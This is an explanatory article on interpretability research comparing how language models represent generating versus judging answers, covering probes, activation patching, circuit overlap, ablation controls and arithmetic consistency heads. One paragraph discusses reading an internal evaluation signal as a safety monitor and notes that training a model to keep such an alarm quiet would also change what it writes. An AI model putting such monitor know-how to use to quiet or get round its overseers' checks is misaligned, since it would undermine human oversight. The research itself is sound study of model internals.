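# Shared and Separate Internal Representations for Generating and Evaluating in One Neural Network

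## Writing answers and judging them with one network

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It can write an answer when given a question, or judge an answer when given both the question and the answer. Companies and researchers use these models for both jobs. Chatbots write replies, and "LLM-as-judge" systems grade other models' replies, pick the best of several drafts or supply scores for further training. Often the same network does both, and only the prompt (the text that goes in) differs.

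How well a network writes or judges answers is little evidence of how it works internally. It might judge an answer with the same internal features that produced it, or with different ones. If the features are the same, changing those it uses to judge should also change what it writes. In research on this question, *generating* means producing an answer to a question piece by piece. *Judging* means reading a question with a finished answer and giving a verdict, rating or preference. An *evaluation signal* is any internal activity that carries information about how good or correct an answer is.

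Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models with roughly 1 to 30 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Anyone can download these models and examine their internals, but outsiders cannot do this with the leading commercial models, which may work differently.

### How the network turns text into the next word

The network first splits its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *PatchLens* (2026), a project that explains model internals to non-experts, gives the example of "Colosseum", which takes four tokens in Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and revises that vector one layer at a time. Google's Gemma 3 27B, which much of this research uses, has 62 layers.

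The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described it as a communication channel: the stream does no processing itself, and every layer reads from it and adds a result back. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and leaving out a rescaling step, layer ℓ does this:

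h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

Here h(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ. Layers only add to the stream, so at any depth it is the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier layers have written. Information stays there unless a later layer writes its negative. In a large model the vector also has thousands of dimensions, so one part can carry a fact about hares and another part an evaluation signal without the two interfering. Two tasks can therefore use different features of the same stream.

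In the equations, "Attn" stands for a set of attention heads, which move information between positions. Each head scores how relevant each available position is to the current one, turns the scores into weights, and copies over a weighted mixture of information from those positions. "MLP" stands for multi-layer perceptron, a block that transforms each position separately and often supplies stored facts. After the last layer, a step called unembedding converts the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The model picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

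Training sets the parameters in stages. In pre-training, the network learns to predict the next token across a large body of text, which includes answers as well as graded homework, reviews, and arguments about who is right. Post-training turns the network into an assistant, partly by having it imitate good replies. Reinforcement learning, usually part of post-training, has the model write answers, scores them, and adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. The scores may come from people, a program that checks the result, or a language model acting as judge.

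### One question, two prompts

Take a question from TriviaQA, a widely used set of trivia: what is the name for a hare's nest? (It is a form.)

The generating prompt is the question followed by "Answer:". Attention heads move information about "hare" and "nest" to the position of the colon, MLP blocks add associated facts, and the unembedding turns the colon's final vector into probabilities. If the network answers correctly, "form" gets the highest probability. The state at the last position before the answer therefore determines the answer's first token.

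The judging prompt can start with exactly the same text as the answering prompt. After "Answer:", it adds the supplied answer, "form", then a line break and a request such as "Is this answer correct?" At the colon, the network computes the same vector from which it would have produced its own answer, although nobody reads that output. Attention heads at later positions can fetch information from the question, the colon and the supplied answer. The verdict appears at the end of the prompt, as the probability of "Yes" against "No". The readout is the step that turns an internal representation into the words of a verdict.

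So a judging run has the makings of the network's own answer available to it. Whether it uses them is an empirical matter.

### Written or handed over: the same state

Attention in these models is causal, meaning that each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the model adds minus infinity to the attention score of every later position, which forces its weight to zero. MLP blocks process each position separately. The state at the tenth token therefore depends only on the first ten tokens.

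The state at the line break after "form" is therefore the same whether the model wrote "form" or a researcher pasted it in, if every token up to that point is the same. Software that saves and reuses a model's intermediate results depends on this property. In *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?*, Zhang (2026) processed a text with Qwen3-4B, saved the results to disk, reloaded them and let the model continue. All 24 tokens it then generated matched those of a run from scratch, and the largest difference in the scores for the next token was 0.02, about what rounding produces.

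One consequence is that the network keeps no hidden record of who wrote the text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) asks Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to decide whether it wrote the opening of its own reply, after warning it of a 50% chance that researchers wrote the opening in advance. In an ordinary run, the model can succeed only by using the wording, for instance how improbable the tokens were given what preceded them.

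The condition about earlier text is easy to break. A judging prompt in *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) opens with "Please act as an impartial judge". The question and answer come after that instruction, so attention heads at every token of both can draw on it, and the states may differ from those in a generating run. Chat formats have a similar effect, because an answer to be judged is quoted in the user's turn, while the model writes an answer in its own turn.

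Even careful work can blur this. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, a Google DeepMind study, state that supplying an answer gives exactly the same representation after it as writing the answer would. That is right for a fixed text. But the answers in their main experiment came from an earlier run in which instructions about rating confidence stood at the start of the prompt, whereas the rating run placed them after the answer. The states they examined are not literally the ones that existed when Gemma 3 27B wrote those answers. For their purpose the later placement was the better choice: at the line break no request for a rating had yet appeared, so an evaluation found there cannot be a response to the request. (The prompt's first line did announce a question and an answer that the model had given before.)

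### How often the two jobs agree

Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, noticed that ChatGPT answered "15" to "what is 7+8?" but "False" to "7+8=15, True or False?" They defined generator-validator consistency as the percentage of cases in which a model's verdict agrees with the answer it has just generated.

A model that always says "correct" would get a perfect score on a naive version of this test, so Li and colleagues added randomness. On some tasks they asked the model for either a right or a wrong answer and checked whether its later verdict matched the request. On others they offered two options in random order, only one of which fitted what the model had generated. Guessing would score 50%. GPT-3.5 averaged 79.1%, GPT-4 75.8% and the open model Alpaca-30B 59.9%. Scores varied widely between tasks. GPT-4 scored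 95.3% on trivia questions and 52.0% on a task about which of two conflicting instructions to follow.

Li and colleagues then trained Alpaca-30B on its own outputs, keeping only the pairs in which answer and verdict agreed. After three rounds, consistency reached about 94%. A model can be consistent and wrong, but accuracy mostly improved as well.

Those models are long obsolete, but newer ones still have the gap. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the probability that a model gives to writing an answer with how strongly it leans towards "Yes" when judging that answer. The correlations were 0.16 for Gemma 2 9B on following instructions, 0.32 for the same model on naming members of a category, and 0.34 for the newer Gemma 4 31B on Python code.

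Part of this is no disagreement at all. Asked for a noble gas, a model will rarely write "oganesson", because people rarely do, yet it should accept the word when judging. Rodriguez and colleagues worked out what to expect from an idealised agent that holds one set of beliefs and uses it for both jobs. Under a simplifying assumption about word frequency, the result is

log [ p(valid) / (1 − p(valid)) ] ≈ log p(y | asked for a right answer) − log p(y | asked for a wrong answer)

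where y is the answer and p(valid) is the probability of a "Yes". Subtracting the last term removes the part of the score that only reflects how common y is. With the better of two such corrections for each task, the three correlations rose to 0.44, 0.50 and 0.39. Qwen 3.5 9B still managed only 0.22 to 0.43 after correction. So a low raw correlation is weak evidence for separate machinery, since even an agent with a single set of beliefs would show one, but something remains after the correction.

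Lin and colleagues tested whether a model judges better on questions that it can answer itself. Eleven judge models, including Llama 3.1 405B and several Gemini, Gemma and Mistral models, marked answers from three weaker models on 21 tasks. The effect at first appears very large. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 score (a measure of how reliably a judge picks out correct answers) of 89 on questions it could answer and 33 on the rest.

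Most of that turned out to be an artefact. All eleven judges leaned towards "Correct", with Mistral Large 2 giving that verdict about 22 percentage points too often. Questions that the judge can answer tend to be easy, the weaker models get them right as well, and a judge that says "Correct" too readily then looks good. Lin and colleagues therefore computed a partial correlation, which holds the correctness of the marked answer fixed:

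r(G,J|A) = [ r(G,J) − r(G,A) · r(J,A) ] / √[ (1 − r(G,A)²) · (1 − r(J,A)²) ]

G is 1 if the judge answers the question correctly, J is 1 if its verdict is right, and A is 1 if the answer it grades is correct. The value was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset, and it never reached 0.5. Lin and colleagues conclude that judging ability is largely independent of generating ability. *UQ* (2025), which tests models on unsolved questions, also found that the model that answers better does not always validate answers better.

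"Largely independent" is a stronger claim than the numbers support. When a judge accepts nearly every correct answer, its knowledge can show only in its verdicts on the wrong ones, so pooling both kinds of answer weakens the measured link. On easy tasks, where the judge answers almost everything correctly, there is hardly any variation to correlate. When the judge received its own earlier answer as a reference, the partial correlation passed 0.5 in 22 of the 33 cases. Some increase was inevitable, because comparing an answer with its own ties the judge's verdict to what it wrote. But the size of the increase suggests that in normal judging these models make rather little use of the answer they would have given, even though they reason step by step before the verdict.

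### Three ways the inside could look

These results leave three broad possibilities open.

1. One signal serves both jobs. Whatever made the network prefer "form" to "burrow" also produces the "Yes" when "form" comes up for judgement.
2. Shared knowledge feeds separate computations. Both jobs draw on the same stored facts about hares, but some components pick an answer and others check it.
3. The two are largely separate. Judging has features of its own, perhaps for what a good answer tends to look like, and agrees with generating mainly because both are often right.

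It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a network uses shared or separate representations to write and judge answers, as an experiment by Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) in *The Future of Facts* illustrates. They trained eight open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, using plain statements and no questions. The models learned to verify a fact before they could produce it, though judging is not always easier in other settings. After further training on a new answer, the models wrote that answer but accepted both it and the old one. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed the same order of learning on real stock prices and basketball scores.

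The same training sentences led to different behaviour in generating and judging, which may mean that the two tasks share knowledge but use separate computations. A single store of associations could also produce this difference if generating picks the strongest association and judging accepts any above a threshold. Similarly, one shared signal with a readout biased towards "Correct" could produce many of the mismatches that Lin and colleagues measured.

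The difference matters first for self-correction. If the network uses one signal both to write answers and to judge them, asking it to check an answer will mostly return its original preference. It will flag answers that were only slightly more probable than the alternatives and pass errors that were much more probable. (Neuroscientists call the corresponding view of confidence a first-order account, and Kumaran and colleagues note that a pure version of it rules out detecting one's own errors.) Working through the problem again could still help, because it gives the network new text to process. If writing and judging are separate computations that share knowledge, checking should help when the network has the right fact but failed to produce it, and should not help when the fact is missing. If the two use largely separate features, the network could catch even errors that it wrote with high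 probability, but it would also reject some good answers for unrelated reasons.

A model's blind spots when judging its own work also depend on how much writing and judging share. If both use one signal, the model will miss the same mistakes it makes when writing, and a different model would be a better judge. If they share only knowledge, the blind spots are limited to wrong facts. A network that has wrongly learned "burrow" will write "burrow" and approve it, but may well catch its own arithmetic error. If the two jobs are largely separate, a model should miss its own errors no more often than similar errors by another model. Because the network has no record of who wrote a text, "its own work" here includes any text it would be likely to write, even if someone else wrote it.

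An internal evaluation might also serve as a safety check. A monitor would read the evaluation signal from the residual stream and raise an alarm when the model writes something that its own internal activity marks as false or harmful. If the same signal guides both writing and evaluation, the alarm would mostly repeat the preference that chose the output, and training the model to keep the alarm quiet would also change what it writes. Shared knowledge with a separate check is the most promising case, because the check could flag an answer that the writing process favoured. A largely separate evaluation might keep working when the way the model writes changes, but for the same reason it could go out of date and continue approving answers that the model no longer gives.

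## How to test whether two tasks share a representation

The claim that generating and judging share a representation can mean four things, each stronger than the one before and each with its own test. The first is that the same information is present during both tasks. The second is that this information lies along the same direction in the residual stream. The third is that the same attention heads and MLP blocks carry it. The fourth is that those components cause both behaviours, so damaging them impairs both.

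| Claim | Test | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Both tasks contain the same information | Train a probe on each task | The model may use the information in neither |
| The information lies along the same direction | Apply one task's probe to the other, and measure the angle between the two probes | The direction may track something else, such as how hard the question is |
| The same components carry it | Find a circuit for each task and count the shared parts | A shared part may do different work in each task |
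| The same components cause both behaviours | Ablate or patch one task's circuit and measure the other task | The damage may be general |

### Probes and directions

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as whether an answer is correct, from a network's activations. The usual kind is linear. It takes the residual stream h at one layer and one token position and computes

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

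Here p is the predicted probability that the answer is correct. Researchers run the model on labelled examples, save h for each one, and adjust the vector w and the number b until p fits the labels. They then score the probe on fresh examples, usually by AUC, the chance that a random correct answer gets a higher p than a random wrong one (0.5 for guessing).

To test whether the network's activations contain information about correctness in both tasks, researchers train one probe on generating runs and another on judging runs. If both probes do well, correctness can be read from the activations in both tasks. This doesn't show that the network uses the information, because a vector with thousands of dimensions contains much information that no later layer uses.

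Token position matters more here than in most probing work. If a generating run and a judging run share the same text up to the end of "form", they are in the same state there, so a probe would get identical scores on both. A useful comparison needs positions where the model does different work for the two tasks, such as the colon before the answer in a generating run and the last token of a judging prompt.

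The vector w is the probe's direction: p rises fastest when h moves along it. To test for a common direction, researchers take the probe from generating runs, leave w unchanged and apply it to judging runs, then do the reverse. AUC suits this transfer test because it ignores b, which may need a different value for each prompt. Researchers can also compare the generating probe's direction u with the judging probe's direction v:

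cos θ = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

A cosine of 1 means two directions are the same, and a cosine of 0 means they are at right angles. In a stream with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, ignoring the sign. A cosine of 0.2 is therefore too large to be chance, even though the directions are 78 degrees apart.

The angle between two directions can badly understate how much they have in common. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, had Qwen3 models judge whether a conclusion follows from some premises. The direction from the average activation for invalid conclusions to the average for valid ones had a cosine of at most 0.26 with the direction the model uses to answer "Yes" or "No". Yet in the 4-billion-parameter model, that answer direction separated valid from invalid conclusions as well as the best probe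 did. The cosine counts every dimension equally, but activations vary widely along some dimensions and hardly at all along others. A variant called the Mahalanobis cosine corrects for this. Transfer is a better test than the cosine because it measures how well a direction separates real activations.

A direction that transfers between tasks may still have no effect on the output. Steering tests for an effect by replacing the activation h with h + αv while the model runs, where v is the direction and α sets the strength of the push. If a direction found while the model judges answers changes which answers it writes, that direction has a causal role in writing. The test also needs random vectors of the same length for comparison, because any large push disturbs the output.

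Probes find only properties that somebody has labelled. A sparse autoencoder supplies directions without labels. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild h from a dictionary of many thousands of directions, using only a few at a time:

h ≈ c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

For each token, almost all the strengths f are zero. The few directions d with a positive strength are the token's active features, and researchers can list which ones appear in both tasks. But a shared feature may have nothing to do with correctness. For example, a question about hares will activate features for hares whether the model is answering it or judging an answer.

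### Patching, circuits and overlap

Activation patching copies internal activity from one run into another to see what it causes. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs. In the clean run the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researchers save its activations. In the corrupted run the prompt is "The Colosseum is in". The patched run repeats the corrupted prompt but replaces one component's activity with the saved version. If "Paris" comes back, that component carried information about the landmark. The usual measure is

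effect = [LD(patched) − LD(corrupted)] / [LD(clean) − LD(corrupted)]

where LD, the logit difference, is the model's raw score for "Paris" minus its raw score for "Rome". An effect of 1 means that the patch fully restored the clean behaviour. For a judging task, the clean prompt could offer "form" as the name of a hare's nest and the corrupted prompt "burrow", with LD as the score for "Yes" minus the score for "No".

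The method of corruption affects the result. Some studies add random noise to the key words instead of swapping them. The most important MLP layers in GPT-2 XL looked two to five times as important with noise as with a swap. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping because noise probably puts the network into states that ordinary text never produces.

Repeating this for every component and connection yields a circuit, but is slow. Even GPT-2 small, from 2019, has 32,491 connections, or edges (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024, *Have Faith in Faithfulness*). Most studies therefore use attribution patching, which estimates every effect at once from the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each activation. Researchers then rank the edges by estimated effect and add them in batches until the chosen edges reproduce the model's behaviour with all other edges corrupted.

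With a circuit for each task, there are two common ways to measure overlap. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of shared edges by the number in either circuit. Intersection over minimum (IoM) divides it by the size of the smaller circuit:

IoU(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

IoM(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|)

They can give opposite impressions. In an arithmetic study of Qwen2.5-1.5B, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, found one circuit of 245 edges and another of 53, with 49 edges in common. The union has 245 + 53 − 49 = 249 edges, so the IoU is 49/249, or about 0.20. The IoM is 49/53, or 0.92. A reader who saw only the first number would call the circuits mostly different, and one who saw only the second would call them nearly the same. In fact the small circuit sits almost entirely inside the large one. With these sizes the IoU could not have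 exceeded 53/245, or 0.22, so 0.20 is close to the maximum. (Both circuits detect errors, at different places in a worked sum, so the figures do not compare generating with judging.)

Whether an overlap counts as high depends on how much overlap to expect by chance and between circuits for the same task. Two random sets of edges, A and B, from a network with N edges share about |A| × |B| / N edges, which is very few for small circuits. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) extracted circuits for the same task in GPT-2 small from 12 random starting points, and pairs of them had an edge IoU of only 0.5 to 0.7. In the same model, Hanna and colleagues found edge IoUs mostly between 0.05 and 0.15 for pairs of unrelated tasks. So an edge IoU of 0.6 between generating and judging would be about as high as the IoU between two circuits for the same task, at least by these methods.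 Components overlap more than edges do, because some components take part in almost every task. In Hanna and colleagues' study, no pair of tasks had a component overlap much below 0.25.

Even when two circuits overlap substantially, we learn little from the overlap about what the shared parts do. Two of the tasks were naming the country of a capital ("Tirana, the capital of") and naming the category of a thing ("diamonds, and other"), and their circuits had a component IoU of 0.58. When Hanna and colleagues ran each circuit on the other task, they found an asymmetry that no single overlap figure can express. The category circuit achieved 61% of the capitals circuit's performance on capitals, but the capitals circuit achieved only 20% of the category circuit's performance on categories.

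In *Circuit Compositions* (2024), the circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting items had some of the highest overlaps with each other, but they did worse than other circuits when run on different tasks. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes sets of attention heads whose removal makes a model's answers resemble those of a person with a particular kind of aphasia. Separate searches for such heads on two tasks, one about Cinderella and one about a sandwich, mostly found more heads in common than expected by chance. Removing only the shared heads did not produce the intended impairment on either task.

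### Ablating one task's circuit and testing the other

The strongest claim needs an intervention that crosses between tasks. It comes in two forms, as Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, explain. Ablating a circuit and leaving the rest of the network alone shows whether the circuit is necessary. Ablating everything else shows whether it is sufficient. Running one task's circuit on another task in this second way measures cross-task faithfulness:

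faithfulness = (m − m₀) / (m₁ − m₀)

where m is the circuit's performance, m₁ that of the whole model on clean prompts and m₀ that of the whole model on corrupted ones.

Cross-task faithfulness can detect sharing that overlap misses. In five models, circuits for grammatical tasks overlapped little with one another or with circuits for reasoning and factual tasks. But when measured by cross-task faithfulness, circuits from each group performed better on their own group's tasks. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) uses the same two measures and concludes that linguistic and arithmetic circuits are largely separate.

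For necessity, the clearest result is a double dissociation, a term from the study of brain injuries. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Switched off | Accuracy at answering | Accuracy at judging |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 80% |
| Answering circuit | 25% | 78% |
| Judging circuit | 79% | 52% |
| Random components, same number and layers | 78% | 77% |

The two middle rows are essential, but either alone would be weak evidence. If removing the answering circuit hurt only answering, answering might just be more easily disrupted by any damage. The opposite pattern in the next row, where only the other task gets worse, rules that out.

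Each of the three possible internal arrangements would produce a different table. If one signal serves both tasks, either ablation should lower the scores in both columns. If shared knowledge feeds separate computations, removing the MLP blocks that supply the facts should hurt both tasks, but some other components should matter to only one. If the machinery is largely separate, ablating each whole circuit would produce something like the invented table.

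Real results can come close to this pattern. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating neurons important for one language task cut performance by 20.4% on other language tasks and by less than 0.5% on tasks in other domains. Neurons for the other domains also mattered most to their own domains, and this was consistent across six models. So these methods can find separate components inside one network, though language and reasoning differ from each other more than writing an answer differs from judging it.

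Patching across tasks is a more specific test than ablation. Suppose a model is about to reject "burrow". Researchers take the activity of certain components from a run in which the model is writing an answer it strongly favours, and copy it into the run where the model is judging "burrow". If this flips the verdict to "Yes", but activity from weakly favoured answers does not, the copied activity represents much the same thing in both tasks. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) used this kind of transfer between two judging formats in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, copying activity from a prompt that asks for a rating into one that asks for a category such as yes or no. A failed transfer is hard to interpret because the components may not carry the evaluation, or later layers may be unable to use it in the new format.

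### When the answer's text is enough

A probe on generating runs can predict whether an answer is right even if the network does not evaluate the answer, because the visible text may be enough to predict its quality. Villuri and colleagues had models write the conclusions of logical proofs and trained probes to predict from the hidden states whether each conclusion was right. Their baseline used ten features computed from the written answer alone, such as its length, format and completeness. With labels from a simple keyword rule, the baseline had an AUC of 0.870 in transfer tests and the probes had 0.856. With more careful labels on the 4-billion-parameter model, the baseline did clearly better, scoring 0.947 against 0.818 under a strict standard of correctness and 0.970 against 0.837 under a lenient one. Adding the hidden states to the baseline did not improve its predictions.

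These small models usually failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which are visibly wrong. A direction for "unfinished sentence" would therefore predict failure in generating runs and a bad verdict in judging runs. It would transfer well between the two tasks even if they shared no representation of correctness.

Labels can produce a false signal too. The keyword rule marked a conclusion as right if it shared enough words with the reference, so the label partly depended on the answer's surface features, and anything in the network that tracked those features could predict the label. When two other language models graded the conclusions against a written standard, the share counted as strictly correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%, and the ranking of the predictors changed.

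Question difficulty is the third problem. At the position just before the answer, a baseline of four difficulty features, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, beat every probe. A probe at that position can predict success from how easy the question is. The same signal would work in judging runs, because answers to easy questions are more often right.

To control for question difficulty, researchers can compare right and wrong answers to the same question. This comparison needs states from the answer itself, because the state at the colon before the answer is the same for every answer the model might write. That state can only indicate how likely the model is to succeed on the question. Researchers can put the judging instructions before the question so that the answer's states are not identical in the generating and judging tasks.

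Villuri and colleagues redesigned the test so that the output could not reveal the result. The model now reads the premises and a proposed conclusion and answers YES or NO, instead of writing a conclusion itself. Half of the 1,200 proposed conclusions are valid. Each of the others differs from a valid one by a single change of meaning, such as an added "not", so the labels are exact. They always test the probes on logical structures absent from the probes' training data.

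Qwen3-0.6B output YES all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was 50%. A probe on its hidden states still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964. Word overlap between premises and conclusion gave an AUC of 0.759, so the probe detected more than surface cues.

Some of the probe's success still had little to do with logic. It scored 0.817 even when the prompt left out the premises, apparently because many altered conclusions are implausible in themselves. When the alteration only swapped the roles of two things in the sentence, the probe scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. That gap is the best evidence of a real check against the premises. Another task removed plausibility as a cue. The model read a series of moves on a grid and a proposed final position, and wrong coordinates look no odder than right ones. The probe scored 0.704 on short paths and 0.581 on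 longer paths, which the model could not follow.

Most of the information the probe found was also in the model's output scores. Ranking the conclusions by the score for YES minus the score for NO gave an AUC of 0.887, and the probe's advantage shrank from 0.076 in the smallest model to 0.008 in the 8-billion-parameter one. The smallest model's threshold was in the wrong place, and moving it raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. A judge that outputs "Correct" too often may therefore have a good evaluation but a badly set threshold. Anyone comparing generating with judging should check these scores before concluding that the model has information when it writes that it lacks when it judges.

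The redesign works only for judging, because generating always has an open output. The best substitute for generating is to use short answers of uniform style and report what the text alone predicts. The experiments were also limited to synthetic English problems and models of up to 8 billion parameters. They show that the usual design cannot establish an internal evaluation in generating runs, but they do not rule one out.

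### Controls for ablation

Ablation experiments usually include a control in which researchers remove random components, but this control rules out less than one might think. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) had Qwen3-0.6B choose between two cities in questions about capitals, and set 12 selected neurons to zero. The model's preference for the right option fell by 27%, while removing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The effect of removing the selected neurons also carried over to new questions. By the usual standards, these neurons help recall capitals.

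Yavuz then replaced these neurons' activity with values from other capital questions, and the answers barely changed. The neurons had nearly the same activity whatever the question. They supplied a constant that the rest of the network relied on, and setting them to zero removed it. In a test across two tasks, zeroing such a constant could hurt both answering and judging, and this could be mistaken for evidence of a shared evaluation. Replacing activity with values from other examples avoids this error, and replacing it with an average usually helps too.

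Random controls can also be too destructive. Feldhus and colleagues removed one attention head and nine MLP blocks that they associate with judging from Qwen2.5-7B, and its accuracy on clinical knowledge questions dropped from 78% to 48%. Despite this large drop, they conclude that the judging components are comparatively separate from knowledge, because removing random sets of the same size lowered accuracy to about 20%. The random sets matched the number and type of components but not their layers. In some models the first MLP block affects nearly every output, so a random set that includes it will do enormous damage, and a chosen set can easily do less. Yavuz made a fairer comparison by matching the layers as well.

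### Errors of attribution patching

Most published circuits rest on estimated effects. Suppose that patching changes a component's activity from a to a + δ, and that M is the output score. The true effect is

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

and attribution patching replaces it with a straight-line estimate from the slope at a:

Δ̂ = ∇M · δ

If the slope is near zero at a, the estimate is too, even when the full change would have a large effect. Hanna and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging the slope over several points between the two inputs. On a subject-verb agreement task in GPT-2 small, the method without averaging needed 1,000 edges before its circuit reproduced any of the behaviour.

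Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace the main error to curvature:

Δ − Δ̂ ≈ ½ δᵀHδ

H is the matrix of second derivatives of M. It depends on everything between the component and the output, which is why earlier corrections based on the component's own curvature failed. Across 14 combinations of model and task, the error on the five most important components for each task ranged from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. The error was consistently large for factual recall, at 42% to 69% in five models, and the best available correction only reduced it to between 32% and 64%. The corrupted prompts in those tests contained a random word, which is a harsh change. Studies of how models answer trivia questions rely on this kind of recall.

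In GPT-2, real patching ranked one attention head 7th in importance for a task about names, but attribution patching ranked it 27th. If attribution patching underrated a shared component like this for only one of the two tasks, the component would appear to belong only to the other.

Zhang and Wang offer a warning score that needs no real patching:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|)

Values near 1 mean that the error may be as large as the estimate. The misranked head scored 1.32, and adding the curvature term moved it up to 12th. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were off by that much. So the score is best for choosing which components to check by real patching. The correction can also make the estimates worse. On the names task in the same model, it raised the error from 22% to 47% until it was split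 into smaller steps.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Comparing a generating circuit with a judging circuit assumes that each task has only one circuit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tested this assumption in networks small enough to list every candidate circuit, and found that several could reproduce the same behaviour. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in GPT-2, a larger model. They searched for a circuit that picks the right name in sentences such as "John and Mary went to the office. John gave a book to", then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and were both 100% accurate, but they shared only 96 edges (an IoU of 4.1%). Random sets of edges of those sizes would share about 46.

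Removing either circuit from the full network cut accuracy to about 46%, when guessing gives 50%, even though nearly all of the other circuit was still in place. Each circuit therefore passed the usual tests of sufficiency and necessity. Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms coexist in normal operation. This goes a little further than the experiment shows, because a search through more than 30,000 edges, with a penalty for repeating the first solution, might assemble a route that works but that the network does not ordinarily use. Either way, two circuits for the same behaviour can have an IoU near zero, so an IoU near zero cannot by itself show that two tasks use separate mechanisms.

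The same ambiguity appears without any penalty. In a second experiment, Yavuz used two-step questions, such as one whose answer is Scar and whose intermediate answer is Simba, the hero of *The Lion King*. Copying the activity of 12 neurons from the first-step question usually made the model favour the intermediate answer. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. Among the questions where the full group worked, two subsets with no neurons in common could each produce this effect alone for 3 of 10 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B.

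*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to detect apparent specialisation that comes from the extraction method. The study extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five Pythia models, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits looked specialised, and those for rare words were larger. But repeated extractions with the same kind of words also differed, and edges found with one kind of word mostly worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance.

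A test may find no difference because it isn't sensitive enough. To check for this, Makou and colleagues also trained small networks on a task with two rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised pair, and confirmed by direct ablation that the rules used different components. The same procedure then detected the difference, both in the edges and in how the circuits performed on each other's task. A study that reports shared components for generating and judging needs a similar check, while one that reports separate components needs the repeated extractions to show that circuits for the two jobs differ more than two circuits for the same job do.

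## Where an answer is computed and where it is checked

Researchers have traced how small networks check simple arithmetic. In a study of sums such as 5 + 8, the models could work out the right answer but did not use it when judging a worked solution. In a study of a number puzzle, a model checked its own attempts reliably. Both checks depend on attention heads near the middle of the network, which compare numbers already in the text.

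### Checking a worked sum

Bertolazzi and colleagues studied four models: Qwen2.5-1.5B, a related model specialised in mathematics, Llama-3.2-3B, and Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters). Each prompt contained a short word problem, a worked solution and the start of a sentence about whether the solution was right. The model supplied the next word, such as "valid" or "invalid".

A correct solution reads "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." The researchers put an error in either the equation ("5 + 8 = 16", followed by 13 apples) or the final answer ("5 + 8 = 13", followed by 16 apples). They call the prompt with the error the clean prompt and the correct solution the corrupted prompt, because the behaviour under study is catching errors. Eight templates supplied 6,000 pairs each for both kinds of error. Every sum adds two single-digit numbers and has a two-digit result.

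Between 100 and 900 edges, less than 0.1% of the total, are enough to reproduce how the model catches these errors, and the circuits for the two kinds of error largely overlap. Most of the edges are in the middle layers, at the position of the final answer. A few more are in higher layers at the end of the prompt, where MLP blocks feed the output.

The middle layers contain what Bertolazzi and colleagues call consistency heads. One of them is head 2 in layer 12 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers. At the digits of the final answer, this head attends to the digits of the equation's result, strongly where the digits match and weakly where they differ. Some other heads attend most to digits that don't match.

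With "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", the check goes roughly like this:

1. The model receives each digit as a separate token, so 16 becomes "1" and "6", and 13 becomes "1" and "3".
2. At the "1" of 13, the consistency head attends strongly to the "1" of 16. This match is worthless as a check, because every result in these tests lies between 10 and 19.
3. At the "3" of 13, the head finds a "6" in the corresponding place, and its attention stays low.
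4. Later layers carry the outcome to the end of the prompt, where MLP blocks raise the score of "invalid".

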